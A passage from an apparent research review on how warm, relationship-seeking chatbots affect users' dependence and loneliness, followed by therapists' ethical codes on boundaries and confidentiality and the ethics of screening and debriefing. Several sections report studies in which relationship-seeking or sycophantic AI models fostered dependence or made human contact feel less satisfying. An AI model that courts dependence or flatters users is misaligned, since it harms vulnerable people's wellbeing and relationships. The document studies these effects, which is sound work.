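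Discussing emotional topics left people with slightly worse emotional health than debating politics did (−0.06 standard deviations). They may have missed out on a benefit rather than been harmed, because compared with the single-session group, people who debated politics had improved, while those who discussed their feelings had stayed about the same.

### Wanting it more while liking it less

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it, because a person can crave a drug or a bet that no longer gives much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this. They calculated whether each participant's separation distress and rating of the model rose or fell over the month. In 23.0% of participants, liking fell while distress rose, a pattern the researchers call decoupled dependency.

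They report how much relationship-seeking increased this pattern as a number needed to harm, meaning how many people must be exposed for one more to be affected. It is the inverse of the difference in risk:

- Relationship-seeking instead of cold models: 1/23 ≈ 0.043, or about 4.3 extra people per 100.
- Relationship-seeking models and emotional topics together, instead of cold models and politics: 1/11 ≈ 0.091, or about 9 extra people per 100.

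The odds ratios imply that about 25% of people using the friendlier models showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those using the cold ones. For the combined comparison, the implied rates were roughly 27% and 18%. Emotional topics alone also had a number needed to harm of 23, so manner and topic contributed about equally here.

This is a statistical pattern, not a diagnosis. It depends on the direction of two trend lines, so a person could fit it by becoming slightly sadder at the end of each week and slightly less impressed with the model, without losing sleep, neglecting a friend or finding it hard to stop. Ratings of the friendlier models also started higher and had more room to fall, so some of the extra cases may reflect novelty wearing off more than a growing need.

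The tests were also one-sided, so they checked only for an increase. Two-sided tests, which allow for a change in either direction, would have roughly doubled the p-value for relationship-seeking alone from 0.025 to 0.05, the conventional limit. The combined result would still have been clear, with its p-value rising from 0.002 to about 0.004.

### Who fared worse with ChatGPT

A trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI gives less reason to blame warmth. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

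At the end of the study, emotional dependence was lower with the engaging voice (β = −0.11) and the neutral voice (β = −0.07) than with text, after adjusting for time spent. This doesn't show that warmth protects people, because software classified 47% of the text version's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The two voices make a better comparison, and users of the more empathetic one were no more dependent. Among heavy users, the neutral voice, rather than the engaging one, was associated with more problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences) than text.

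However, adjusting for time may hide some of warmth's effect. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. If an expressive voice keeps people talking and long conversations make them dependent, the adjustment removes that part of the harm from the comparison.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT fared worse on every measure: they ended the month lonelier and more dependent, saw less of other people, and reported more problematic use. The researchers adjusted for how each person scored at the start, but they couldn't assign people to be heavy users. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

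Fang and colleagues also looked for characteristics associated with bad outcomes. People who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent, as did older participants and those who trusted ChatGPT more or saw it as a friend. People who tended to become strongly attached to others, or who avoided their own emotions, ended up lonelier.

Their answers about empathy are especially relevant to the difference between warmth and relationship-seeking. People who thought ChatGPT recognised their negative emotions and expressed concern socialised more with other people, while those who thought it was affected by their emotions and shared them were more dependent on it. These were exploratory correlations, though, and the researchers asked about empathy only at the end, so people may have come to believe that ChatGPT shared their feelings because they had grown attached to it.

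The trial is also a rare test of whether vulnerable people react more strongly. Among participants who were already more dependent near the start, those with the engaging voice finished less dependent than those with text (β = −0.13). Personal conversations were also associated with less dependence in this group than open-ended ones. We would expect the opposite if expressive assistants were especially harmful to people prone to dependence. But the text version was also empathetic, and the "starting" measure came after a week of use, when ChatGPT could already have affected people. Dependence also averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the trial included few people with a serious problem.

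Ordinary use of ChatGPT seems similarly uneven. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these cues. An average over all users can therefore look reassuring without reflecting much about the people who rely on the assistant most.

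### Does it make people less lonely?

The best argument for a warm assistant is that some people have nobody else to talk to on a given evening. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Over a week, people also felt less lonely after their conversations. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit, which suggests that an assistant needs some warmth to reduce loneliness.

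Some users have also reported much larger benefits. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people Replika hadn't helped may have stopped using it. But if the app helped even a few of these 30 people, that would be a strong reason to keep some of what made it comforting.

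The benefit is harder to find over longer periods. Loneliness fell slightly during the ChatGPT trial, but participants also socialised less. Every participant used a chatbot, so there was no chatbot-free group, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused both changes. Kirk and colleagues, who included cold models for comparison, found no gain in social health from relationship-seeking.

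In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned participants to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People with a stronger wish for connection tended to see Replika as more human-like, and people who saw it that way reported that chatting with it affected their relationships more. This fits the idea that lonely people react more strongly, but the researchers did not randomly assign people's wish for connection or view of Replika, so these links may not be causal.

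These findings are compatible, because someone can feel better for an hour after a conversation and be just as lonely a month later. That relief is still worth having, as long as people don't give up something better to get it.

An assistant that always agrees could make that trade more likely. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments and surveys, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 participants in total. Over time, sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. These findings concern sycophancy rather than warmth, but the two often occur together, as they did in the steered models.

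### People who use chatbots for company

Companion services are more likely than general assistants to attract people who want a relationship, so they offer a closer look at vulnerable users. On Character.AI, people chat with invented characters, from romantic partners to therapists. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the service, 237 of whom also shared their chats.

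Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of the shared sessions. A company that asked users only about their main purpose would therefore miss much of the emotional use.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from the chatbots and more willing to disclose personal things to them. Those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being (β = −0.48), especially if they used the chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot. Yet across all users, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, so heavy use alone is a poor sign of harm, and the reason for it seems to matter more.

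Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether confiding in a chatbot made isolated people feel worse or whether they already felt bad when they started. A woman who becomes depressed after a divorce may lose touch with the couple's friends and start confiding in a chatbot character every night. She would have a small network, high disclosure and low well-being even if the chatbot had done her no harm, or had helped a little. The survey also covered only current users, so it missed anyone who had recovered and deleted the app.

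The people who shared their chats were also atypical. They disclosed more and had lower well-being than those who kept their chats private, according to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the published version of the study.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that having a small social network matters either less or more for the well-being of people who use chatbots for company. It might matter less if chatbots made up for missing friends. They do show that isolated people share more of their personal lives with these services. The researchers didn't vary the characters' warmth, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have confided less in a cooler character.

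### Attachment, addiction or ordinary use?

Researchers disagree about whether to call reliance on assistants "addiction". Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue against the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", mainly on the grounds that there is too little evidence of people suffering harmful consequences or becoming less able to function. Someone might use ChatGPT daily and hate to lose it without being addicted, just as they might with a car.

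Others think some people do have a serious problem. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), a University of British Columbia report, describes research led by Karen Shen on people whose chatbot use was affecting their daily lives. Shen and her colleagues used Reddit posts to identify three kinds of excessive use: escapist role-play, companionship, and an endless pursuit of answers. Warmth is an obvious explanation only for companionship. Reddit posts can show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

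Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could worsen psychosis in vulnerable people. The paper is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations. It gives doctors a reason to ask patients about their chatbot use, but it can't establish how large the risk is or whether warmth contributes to it.

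Much of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers often adapt them from scales for social media or smartphone addiction, and the resulting questionnaires can fail to distinguish emotional from practical dependence. A programmer who feels lost when Claude is offline and a teenager who can't sleep without saying goodnight to it could get similar scores. The review also cites Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers, which linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

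Some measures of dependence make warmth look harmful almost by definition. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China who used AI companions or chatbots. Two of their six indicators of dependence were feeling understood by the AI and relying on it to manage emotions. A person who found an assistant understanding would score higher on the first even if they could easily stop using it. The paper's title implies that loneliness increases the risk, but the survey took place at one point in time and cannot show that loneliness made anyone respond more strongly.

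Attachment is also distinct from harm. People can grieve when a company changes an assistant's personality, which suggests the bond was real to them but not that it harmed them. An October 2026 editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, proposes studying people who stay distressed, or whose daily lives suffer, because they cannot adapt to such a change. It calls this "AI attachment dysregulation" and says it is "not an established syndrome".

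In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chat histories rather than questionnaires. They examined 114 histories from 110 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, leaving out pure role-play. They counted reliance as excessive when it seemed compulsive, excluded other people or weakened the person's own judgment. They found at least one behaviour associated with overreliance in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. They found visible harm in 12 histories (10.5%).

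These users had chosen companion apps and agreed to share their chats, so the percentages don't apply to people who use ChatGPT for work. Chats also show only the harm that people mention. The gap between 63.2% and 10.5% is still a good reason not to treat every sign of reliance as harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend looking for behaviours that recur and build on one another, instead of reacting to a single message.

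### Are vulnerable people more drawn to warmth?

The most direct evidence comes from young adolescents. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), a University of Denver study, showed two written conversations to 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. In both, a chatbot advised a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. The relational chatbot said it cared and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens". The transparent one was supportive but more formal, and said that AI doesn't experience feelings.

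Among the 253 adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. The figures for parents were 53.4% and 28.8%. Adolescents rated the relational chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 out of 5, compared with 2.83) and trust (3.95, compared with 3.64). Kim and colleagues conclude that the two seemed equally helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant in their adjusted analysis. But the average scores for helpfulness were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than the one for trust, so the transparent style may well have made the chatbot seem less helpful.

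Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were more anxious than those who preferred the transparent one, by 6.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. They also reported more stress, and their parents rated their family relationships as worse. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly. Only about 35 adolescents in the comparison preferred the transparent chatbot. Most of those who preferred the relational one were probably not distressed, since their average scores were close to the norm.

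This is a sign that warmth, or at least relationship-seeking, appeals more to vulnerable adolescents, but it doesn't show that they come to rely on it more. In Kirk's trial, the early appeal of a friendly model faded, and the adolescents here only read two short conversations and never talked to either chatbot. The conversations also differed in several ways, so an anxious 12-year-old might have liked the sympathy, the promise of loyalty, or the lack of reminders that the chatbot was a machine.

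The evidence that vulnerable people use assistants more, and for more personal things, is stronger than the evidence that warmth affects them more than other people. The adolescents' preferences support a stronger effect, but the results for people already dependent on ChatGPT suggest the opposite, and neither study measured how warmth alone affects vulnerable people's reliance. A trial like Kirk's could test this if it recruited enough lonely or distressed people to compare them with everyone else and included a model that was kind but claimed no feelings.

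Even if a friendly manner made everyone slightly and equally more inclined to talk to an assistant instead of a person, the risk would not be equal. Someone with a partner and several close friends might lose one conversation among many, while the widower might lose his weekly call to his sister.

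## What do professional codes require of someone who invites confidences?

Psychologists and counsellors invite confidences as part of their work, and some clients come to depend on them, so their professional bodies have written down what practitioners owe the people who confide in them. Three widely used codes are the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) and the *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026) from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP). Different rules apply to helpline volunteers and others who listen but don't provide treatment.

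BACP published its new framework in August 2026 and made it mandatory from 3 November, according to its *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026 FAQs*. Both American bodies are also revising their codes. The American Counseling Association (ACA) planned to adopt a shorter code in autumn 2026, but Lynn Linde, its chief of professional practice, said in NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) that the code's core values and ethical principles would not change. The American Psychological Association's new code was still a draft in August, when the convention programme *Ethics Committee Presents* listed a session on it. The American rules described here come from the counsellors' 2014 code and the psychologists' 2017 code.

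These duties come with a professional role. The psychologists' code doesn't cover purely private conduct, so a psychologist who comforts a neighbour needs no consent form, however kind she is. Practitioners must also avoid appearing to take on the role by accident. The American Counseling Association requires counsellors who give advice on the radio or online to take reasonable precautions so that nobody infers a professional counselling relationship.

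### Competence, and emergencies outside it

All three codes limit practitioners to work they are competent to do, because clients usually can't judge this. If a client tells a couples' counsellor that she hears voices telling her not to eat, she needs someone who can recognise and treat psychosis, even if the counsellor is an excellent listener. Under the American Counseling Association's code, a counsellor who lacks the competence to help must not start or continue the relationship, and should suggest suitable alternatives. If the client declines them, the counsellor must still stop, which is hard on someone who has finally told one person and can't face telling another.

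The American Psychological Association's code is more permissive when no suitable service is available. A psychologist with closely related training may then take the client on if she makes a reasonable effort to learn what she lacks. In an emergency, she doesn't need related training. Suppose snow has closed the road to a village, and a man there tells a visiting psychologist, who designs recruitment tests, that he is going to kill himself. She may help him so that he isn't left without any service, but she must stop once the emergency ends or appropriate help becomes available.

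This exception allows imperfect help because it can be better than none, but only when nothing better is available and the arrangement is temporary. It would not allow the psychologist to keep the man as a regular patient because he liked talking to her.

Competence can also lapse. A therapist going through a divorce, for example, may listen poorly to a client who is thinking of leaving her husband. Both American codes require practitioners to watch for personal problems that interfere with their work and to limit or suspend it if necessary. Barnett (2019) counts self-care as an ethical obligation for this reason.

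### What clients should know before they confide

The American Psychological Association requires psychologists to discuss the limits of confidentiality, and the foreseeable uses of what they learn, at the outset unless this is unfeasible or inadvisable. The American code for counsellors requires them to return to the subject throughout counselling. The usual exceptions to confidentiality are disclosures required by law and those needed to protect someone from serious harm. A father might tell his counsellor in their first session that he has started hitting his son. If the law requires her to report this and she did not warn him beforehand, she has exposed him to an investigation he could not foresee.

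If she had warned him, he might have said nothing, and the boy would have gone on being hit. The codes accept that risk so that clients can choose what they reveal. Blanchard and Farber found that clients often hide suicidal thoughts because they fear the practical consequences. But a clear explanation can also reduce exaggerated fear. A therapist can explain that suicidal thoughts without immediate danger don't usually lead to commitment.

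The American Counseling Association expects counsellors who must break confidentiality to tell the client beforehand where possible, involve the client in the decision, and reveal only what is essential. It also allows them to ask for private information only when it benefits the counselling. A counsellor treating a fear of flying can ask about the panic attack on the client's last flight, but shouldn't ask about his marriage just because he seems ready to talk. In the chatbot experiments, questions drew out more disclosure than sympathy did, so a rule about questions may matter more than one about tone.

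Informed consent covers the rest of what the client is agreeing to. BACP's *Ethical Framework 2026 Glossary of Terms* (2026) defines it as consent from someone who knows the reasonably foreseeable good and bad implications of therapy, explained in a way they can understand. A man about to start trauma treatment after an assault should know that he will have to go over it repeatedly and may feel worse for a while. Otherwise he could take the distress as a sign that the treatment is failing and leave. If a treatment has no established techniques yet, psychologists must say so and describe the risks and alternatives.

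Counsellors have to explain their qualifications and the limits of their services. The American Counseling Association treats consent as a continuing process, which makes sense because nobody can predict in the first session what will come up later.

### Avoiding a second relationship

A multiple relationship exists when a psychologist is in a professional role with someone and also has, or promises, another role with that person or someone close to them. Psychologists must avoid such a relationship if it could reasonably be expected to impair their judgment or effectiveness, or to risk exploitation or harm. Suppose a therapist hires a client she is treating for depression to rebuild her kitchen. If he does the work badly, she has a reason to be angry with him that is unrelated to his treatment. He may also hesitate to tell her that he has started drinking on the job.

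A second relationship between therapist and client is riskier for the client because he has confided in her and she mostly hasn't confided in him. She knows what he is ashamed of and what he wants to hear. Under the principles in the American Psychological Association's draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), psychologists would be expected to recognise such differences in power and guard against misusing their influence.

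All three codes forbid sexual relationships with current clients. The American codes also forbid them after therapy ends, for at least two years for psychologists and five for counsellors, and set conditions on any that begin later. American counsellors also may not have a personal virtual relationship with a current client, such as being friends on social media.

Whether other second relationships are acceptable depends on the circumstances. The American Psychological Association states that those not reasonably expected to cause impairment, exploitation or harm "are not unethical". For example, the only therapist in a small town may have a client who teaches her daughter. The British Psychodrama Association's *Ethical Principles and Code of Professional Conduct* (2024) recognises that such overlaps can be unavoidable, and makes the practitioner responsible for clarifying and managing them.

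### Ending care without abandoning the client

The American Counseling Association forbids counsellors to abandon or neglect clients, and requires them to help arrange continued treatment when illness, a holiday or the end of counselling interrupts it. A client who has just described childhood abuse for the first time, for example, shouldn't lose their counsellor without warning. Members of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy must give reasonable notice of planned breaks and, when it is safe, of endings. They also need a clinical will, which names someone to contact clients if the practitioner dies.

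Under both American codes, a therapist should end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. This is the closest the codes come to a direct rule against emotional dependence. A lonely man may look forward to every session but get nothing from them except company. His therapist should then prepare him for an ending and suggest other sources of help, even though both would like to continue and she would lose the fee.

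### Boundary crossings and boundary violations

*The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), by the psychiatrists Thomas Gutheil and Glen Gabbard, sets out the standard way of thinking about departures from a clinician's usual role, in matters such as time, place, money, gifts, language, self-disclosure and touch. It uses "boundary crossing" as a neutral term for any departure from usual practice, and "boundary violation" for a crossing that harms or exploits the patient.

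The same act can be a legitimate extension of a boundary or a way of exploiting the client. The American Counseling Association gives visiting a client's sick relative in hospital as an example of extending a boundary. A counsellor might make one visit because a client whose mother is dying has asked her to meet the family. She gets his consent, consults a colleague, and writes down beforehand why she is going and what could go wrong. Another counsellor might keep turning up uninvited because he enjoys being needed, and ask the client not to mention it. His visits would exploit the client even if the client were grateful for them.

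Under Gutheil and Gabbard's definition, a therapist may not know until afterwards whether a crossing does harm. Consultation and a written rationale help because she has to explain the plan while she can still change it. The American counsellors' rule on gifts works similarly. Before accepting a gift, a counsellor should consider what it is worth, why the client is offering it and why she wants to accept or decline it.

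### Self-disclosure, contact between sessions and affection

None of the three codes bans therapists from talking about themselves. A therapist might tell a grieving client that the first birthday after her own father's death was harder than the funeral, then ask what he is dreading. This disclosure is brief and keeps the attention on him. If she goes on to describe her quarrel with her brother over the will, the client may end up comforting her. She also can't invent a bereavement to build rapport, because BACP's principles include honesty and the American counsellors' principles include truthfulness.

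The evidence on therapist self-disclosure is fairly favourable. In a 2001 experiment by Mary Barrett and Jeffrey Berman, 18 trainee therapists each disclosed more about themselves to one client and less to another. Clients whose therapists disclosed more reported less distress from their symptoms and liked their therapist better. Because the comparison was between clients of the same therapist, the result can't be explained by better therapists disclosing more. But the study had only 36 clients, and the therapists almost inevitably knew which client was meant to get which treatment.

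Jennifer Henretty and colleagues (2014) combined a larger group of experiments and found that people viewed counsellors more favourably, and said they were more likely to confide in them, when the counsellors disclosed something about themselves. Disclosures that revealed a similarity between counsellor and client were among those that had favourable effects. Many of these experiments used volunteers who imagined being clients, and they measured how willing people said they were to confide, not whether they did. In a 2018 review of 21 studies, mostly of real therapy, Clara Hill and colleagues found that therapists' self-disclosure was often followed by a better relationship and improved functioning. Some clients reacted badly, though, and the studies couldn't establish cause and effect.

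Together, these studies support occasional, relevant and truthful self-disclosure by a trained therapist. They offer little guidance about therapists who talk about themselves constantly, since the therapists studied generally didn't.

Contact between sessions can help too. In dialectical behaviour therapy, which Marsha Linehan developed for chronically suicidal people, clients can phone their therapist for coaching in a crisis. As part of the treatment, clients who harm themselves normally have to wait 24 hours before calling for coaching, so that contact with the therapist doesn't become a reward for self-harm. Trials support the therapy as a whole, but that doesn't show how much the calls contribute.

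Counselling Tutor, a training site, advises counsellors to discuss contact between sessions with the client and offer a realistic amount, because a sudden change can be unsettling. Suppose a counsellor answers a client's texts at midnight for three weeks, then stops because she is exhausted. The client may conclude that he has done something wrong. The counsellor could probably have kept up one short call on Thursdays instead. Answering midnight texts from one favourite client may also be unfair, since Barnett counts singling anyone out for better or worse care as a breach of justice.

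Expressions of affection need similar judgment. "I was worried about you after last week" may be true, and it shows the client that the therapist noticed her distress. A client who is told "You're my favourite client" may hide a relapse to keep that position. Saying "I love you" is riskier still, because a client may reasonably hear it as an offer of another kind of relationship. Hugging a bereaved client at the end of a session could be a helpful boundary crossing for one person and an intrusion for another, so the therapist has to know how that client is likely to receive it.

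### Warmth with someone to answer to

These codes allow practitioners to be warm. BACP added compassion to its principles in the 2026 framework, asking members to hold "compassion and kindness at the core of all our work". The American Counseling Association calls trust the cornerstone of the counselling relationship. A therapist can therefore be as warm in tone as she likes, provided the warmth serves the client and doesn't promise a friendship or romance that her role rules out.

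Warmth can also affect a counsellor's judgment, which is one reason for supervision, the regular discussion of cases with an experienced colleague. If a counsellor said she had started giving one client an extra half-hour every week, her supervisor would probably ask why. BACP requires the supervisor to be independent of the practitioner's line manager, so that practitioners don't have to admit doubts about a client to the person who decides on their promotion. The American psychoanalysts' code, APsA (2026), describes continuous self-examination and liberal use of consultation as safeguards for the patient.

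Practitioners are also accountable for their mistakes. BACP members must promptly explain a mistake to the person affected, apologise and act to limit the harm. They must carry insurance and can lose their registration if they break the rules. The American Psychological Association can expel members, and licensing boards can adopt its code and impose their own penalties. These safeguards still depend heavily on someone noticing and complaining, which is difficult for a client who is attached to the therapist. The codes also provide no evidence of how often practitioners follow them.

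### Whom do the boundaries protect?

The psychologist Arnold Lazarus argued in *How Certain Boundaries and Ethics Diminish Therapeutic Effectiveness* (1994) that rigid boundaries often protect therapists to the detriment of their clients. He had played tennis with some clients and socialised with others, and thought this had helped some of them. In his view, therapists who refuse all such contact for fear of a lawsuit put protecting themselves ahead of treating clients humanely. His concern is understandable if, for example, a man with no family invites his therapist to his wedding and she declines with a form letter.

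Gabbard replied in the same journal. He and Gutheil had already observed that sexual misconduct usually begins with smaller violations and escalates. Therapists are not impartial judges of whether their own exceptions are harmless. A client who depends on her therapist may also find it hard to turn down a game of tennis, or to say afterwards that she wishes it hadn't happened.

The argument from escalation is weaker than it sounds as a prediction. Suppose one therapist in 100 eventually has sex with a client, having begun with small departures from the role. If half of the other 99 have also made small departures, only about 2% of those who make them go on to sexual misconduct. Gutheil and Gabbard accepted that many crossings lead to nothing worse, and in 1998 they warned regulators against misusing their theory. The reply's point about judgment still holds. The client bears most of the harm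 if the therapist is wrong, so the therapist shouldn't be the only person to assess the risk.

Lazarus's criticism applies more to defensive practice than to the current codes. The counsellors' code lets a counsellor attend a client's wedding, with precautions, and the psychologists' code allows harmless second relationships. But some rules do seem to protect the practitioner more than the client. For example, a counsellor must stop when a client refuses a referral, which keeps her within her competence but may leave the client with nobody. The duties to explain confidentiality and to end therapy that isn't helping clearly favour the client, because a practitioner who follows them can lose information or income.

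How strict the boundaries should be is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is limited. Complaints and court cases reveal boundary crossings that went badly, but crossings that helped rarely leave a public record. A fair test would compare clients whose therapists follow strict rules with clients whose therapists make exceptions under supervision, and would follow both groups long enough to detect harm that appears only after therapy ends.

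## What rules apply to helpers who can listen but not treat?

Crisis-line volunteers, aid workers and sociologists hear about suicide, violence and grief, often without being qualified to treat anyone. The competence rules for therapists don't suit them, because a volunteer who had to stop whenever a problem was beyond her skill would have to end most calls. Several fields instead follow the principle that a listener shouldn't draw out a problem without some means of responding to it.

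Which questions this principle allows helpers to ask depends on what counts as a response. If only treatment counted, volunteers could not ask callers about suicide, but if giving out a phone number were enough, anyone could ask about anything. Most fields have settled on a standard between these two.

### Screening people who haven't complained

Someone who goes to a doctor with a lump wants to know what it is. Screening means testing people who haven't asked, so whoever offers the test needs good grounds for thinking that the result will help them. In a report for the World Health Organization (WHO), Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, set out ten criteria that doctors still use:

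1. The condition is an important health problem.
2. There is an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The disease has a recognisable latent or early stage.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. People find the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding and treating cases is reasonable compared with other medical spending.
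10. Screening is a continuing process, not a single campaign.

Only two of the ten are about the test itself. A perfectly accurate test would still fail if there were no treatment or the nearest clinic had no room. People who had felt well would then worry about a diagnosis they could do nothing about.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that advises American doctors on prevention, applied similar reasoning to depression. USPSTF (2002) recommended screening adults in practices that had systems for diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. USPSTF's *Depression in Adults* (2009) recommended it in practices with "staff-assisted depression care supports", meaning clinical staff who help the doctor by coordinating care, managing cases or providing treatment. It advised against routine screening in practices without such staff, though a doctor might still have reason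 to screen a particular patient.

This advice rested on evidence as well as ethics. O'Connor's *Screening for depression in adults and older adults in primary care* reviewed the research and concluded that screening without these supports was unlikely to improve depression, even though treatment can work for adults of all ages. A questionnaire can identify a depressed man, but he may never start treatment, or may stop after a week because nobody phones to check on him.

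In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) dropped its advice against screening for depression without supports, because such supports had become much more widely available. It still tied the benefit to practices with "adequate systems in place". The current version, *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), recommends depression screening for all adults, and the USPSTF still stresses that those who screen positive need further assessment and care. It found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults for suicide risk.

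### Asking about violence at home

In 2013 the WHO advised health workers to ask a woman about partner violence when she has an injury or condition that violence may have caused or made worse, rather than asking every woman. It said they should ask only if the service has at least a written procedure, training in how to ask and respond, a private setting, confidentiality, and a referral system.

Suppose the woman with the wine-stained carpet goes to a clinic with a sprained wrist, and her partner comes too. A nurse who asks about violence in front of him could put her in danger. The nurse needs a way to see her alone, a record he can't read, and somewhere to send her if she says yes.

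The WHO's 2014 handbook for clinicians, *Health care for women subjected to intimate partner violence or sexual violence*, offers simple ways for every health worker to help, including those who aren't specialists. Safer Families, an Australian research centre, summarises its five steps with the acronym LIVES: listen, inquire about needs, validate, enhance safety, and support. Validating means showing the woman that the nurse believes her and that she isn't to blame. Enhancing safety means planning how she could protect herself if her partner is violent again. These steps are much less than treatment, but they take more than a sympathetic manner. Safer Families' *Service Readiness Assessment Tool* therefore checks whether clinics have made particular staff responsible for this work, and whether anyone mentors and supervises them.

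Identifying abuse doesn't seem to achieve much by itself. Joanne Klevens and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned about 2,700 women at clinics in the Chicago area to one of three groups. The first answered questions about partner violence, and those who reported it received a list of local services. The second received the list without any questions, and the third received neither. A year later, the groups did not differ significantly in quality of life or in further violence. The questions did no measurable harm either. But a list is a weak response, so we can learn little from this trial about what a trained advocate could have done.

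The USPSTF disagrees with the WHO about which women clinicians should ask about abuse. In 2018 it recommended screening all women of reproductive age, but also told clinicians to give women who screen positive ongoing support or refer them to it. Both bodies expect a clinician who asks about abuse to have some help to offer.

### Asking about needs a clinic cannot meet

Doctors also ask about hunger, housing and unemployment, which they can rarely do much about. Garg, Boynton-Jarrett and Dworkin argue in *Avoiding the Unintended Consequences of Screening for Social Determinants of Health* (2016) that screening for any condition without the capacity to link people to appropriate treatment is "ineffective and, arguably, unethical". A mother who tells a paediatrician that she is skipping meals may reasonably expect help. If she gets none, she has revealed something embarrassing for no benefit,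 and she may trust the doctor less.

Garg and his co-authors favour asking about needs such as food, provided that the clinic works with local services and asks all its patients. Asking only those who look poor would reinforce stereotypes. Garg's team also wants doctors to find out what families would like done. In one study they cite, 106 of 340 families screened positive for food insecurity and 107 requested help with food, but only 57 did both. Automatic referrals for those who screened positive would have gone to 49 families who hadn't asked for help and missed 50 who had.

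One reply is that being asked and heard has value even if the clinic can't solve the problem. When Elena Byhoff and colleagues (2019) interviewed patients and caregivers about such questions, people generally thought them worth asking, while recognising limits to what health care could do. A doctor can also use the answer to adjust treatment. If a man with diabetes runs out of food at the end of each month, his usual dose of insulin could become dangerous, and his doctor can change it even if she can't find him food. The US National Academies (2019) call this "adjustment", as distinct from "assistance".

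This reply is convincing when the doctor can use the answer or says beforehand that she may not be able to help. It is weaker when the question sounds like an offer of help. A question on a clinic form about whether you have enough to eat implies that someone there can do something about it. A doctor who tells patients why she is asking avoids most of this problem, even if she has nothing more to offer.

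### Getting people to talk after a trauma

Psychological debriefing provides the most thorough test of drawing out a painful story without further treatment. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) traces it to efforts to keep up soldiers' morale after combat. In the 1980s it spread to civilians, including train drivers who had seen people jump in front of their trains and jurors in disturbing murder trials. Some employers, including banks in Britain and Australia, made it compulsory.

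A typical session had seven stages: an introduction, the facts, the person's thoughts, their emotional reactions, reassurance that such reactions are normal, planning for the future, and disengagement. Going over the event early was meant to prevent PTSD. Employers liked the sessions partly because they hoped to be protected from lawsuits.

Rose and colleagues found 15 randomised trials of single-session debriefing, most of poor quality, and could combine data from nine. Debriefing did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress. On average, the debriefed groups had slightly worse PTSD symptoms at every follow-up, by 0.11 standard deviations at one to four months, 0.26 at six to thirteen months and 0.17 at three years. Only the middle difference was statistically significant, and barely so (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.50). Only one trial, the study of burns patients described earlier, found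 a significantly higher risk of PTSD after about a year. The odds were 2.51 times as high in the debriefed group, which began with worse injuries.

The trials therefore give good reason to think debriefing doesn't work, but weaker reason to think it does harm. Most people recover from early symptoms without treatment, so debriefing everyone makes many people relive the event for no benefit. The review concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop, and suggested finding and treating the people who develop problems.

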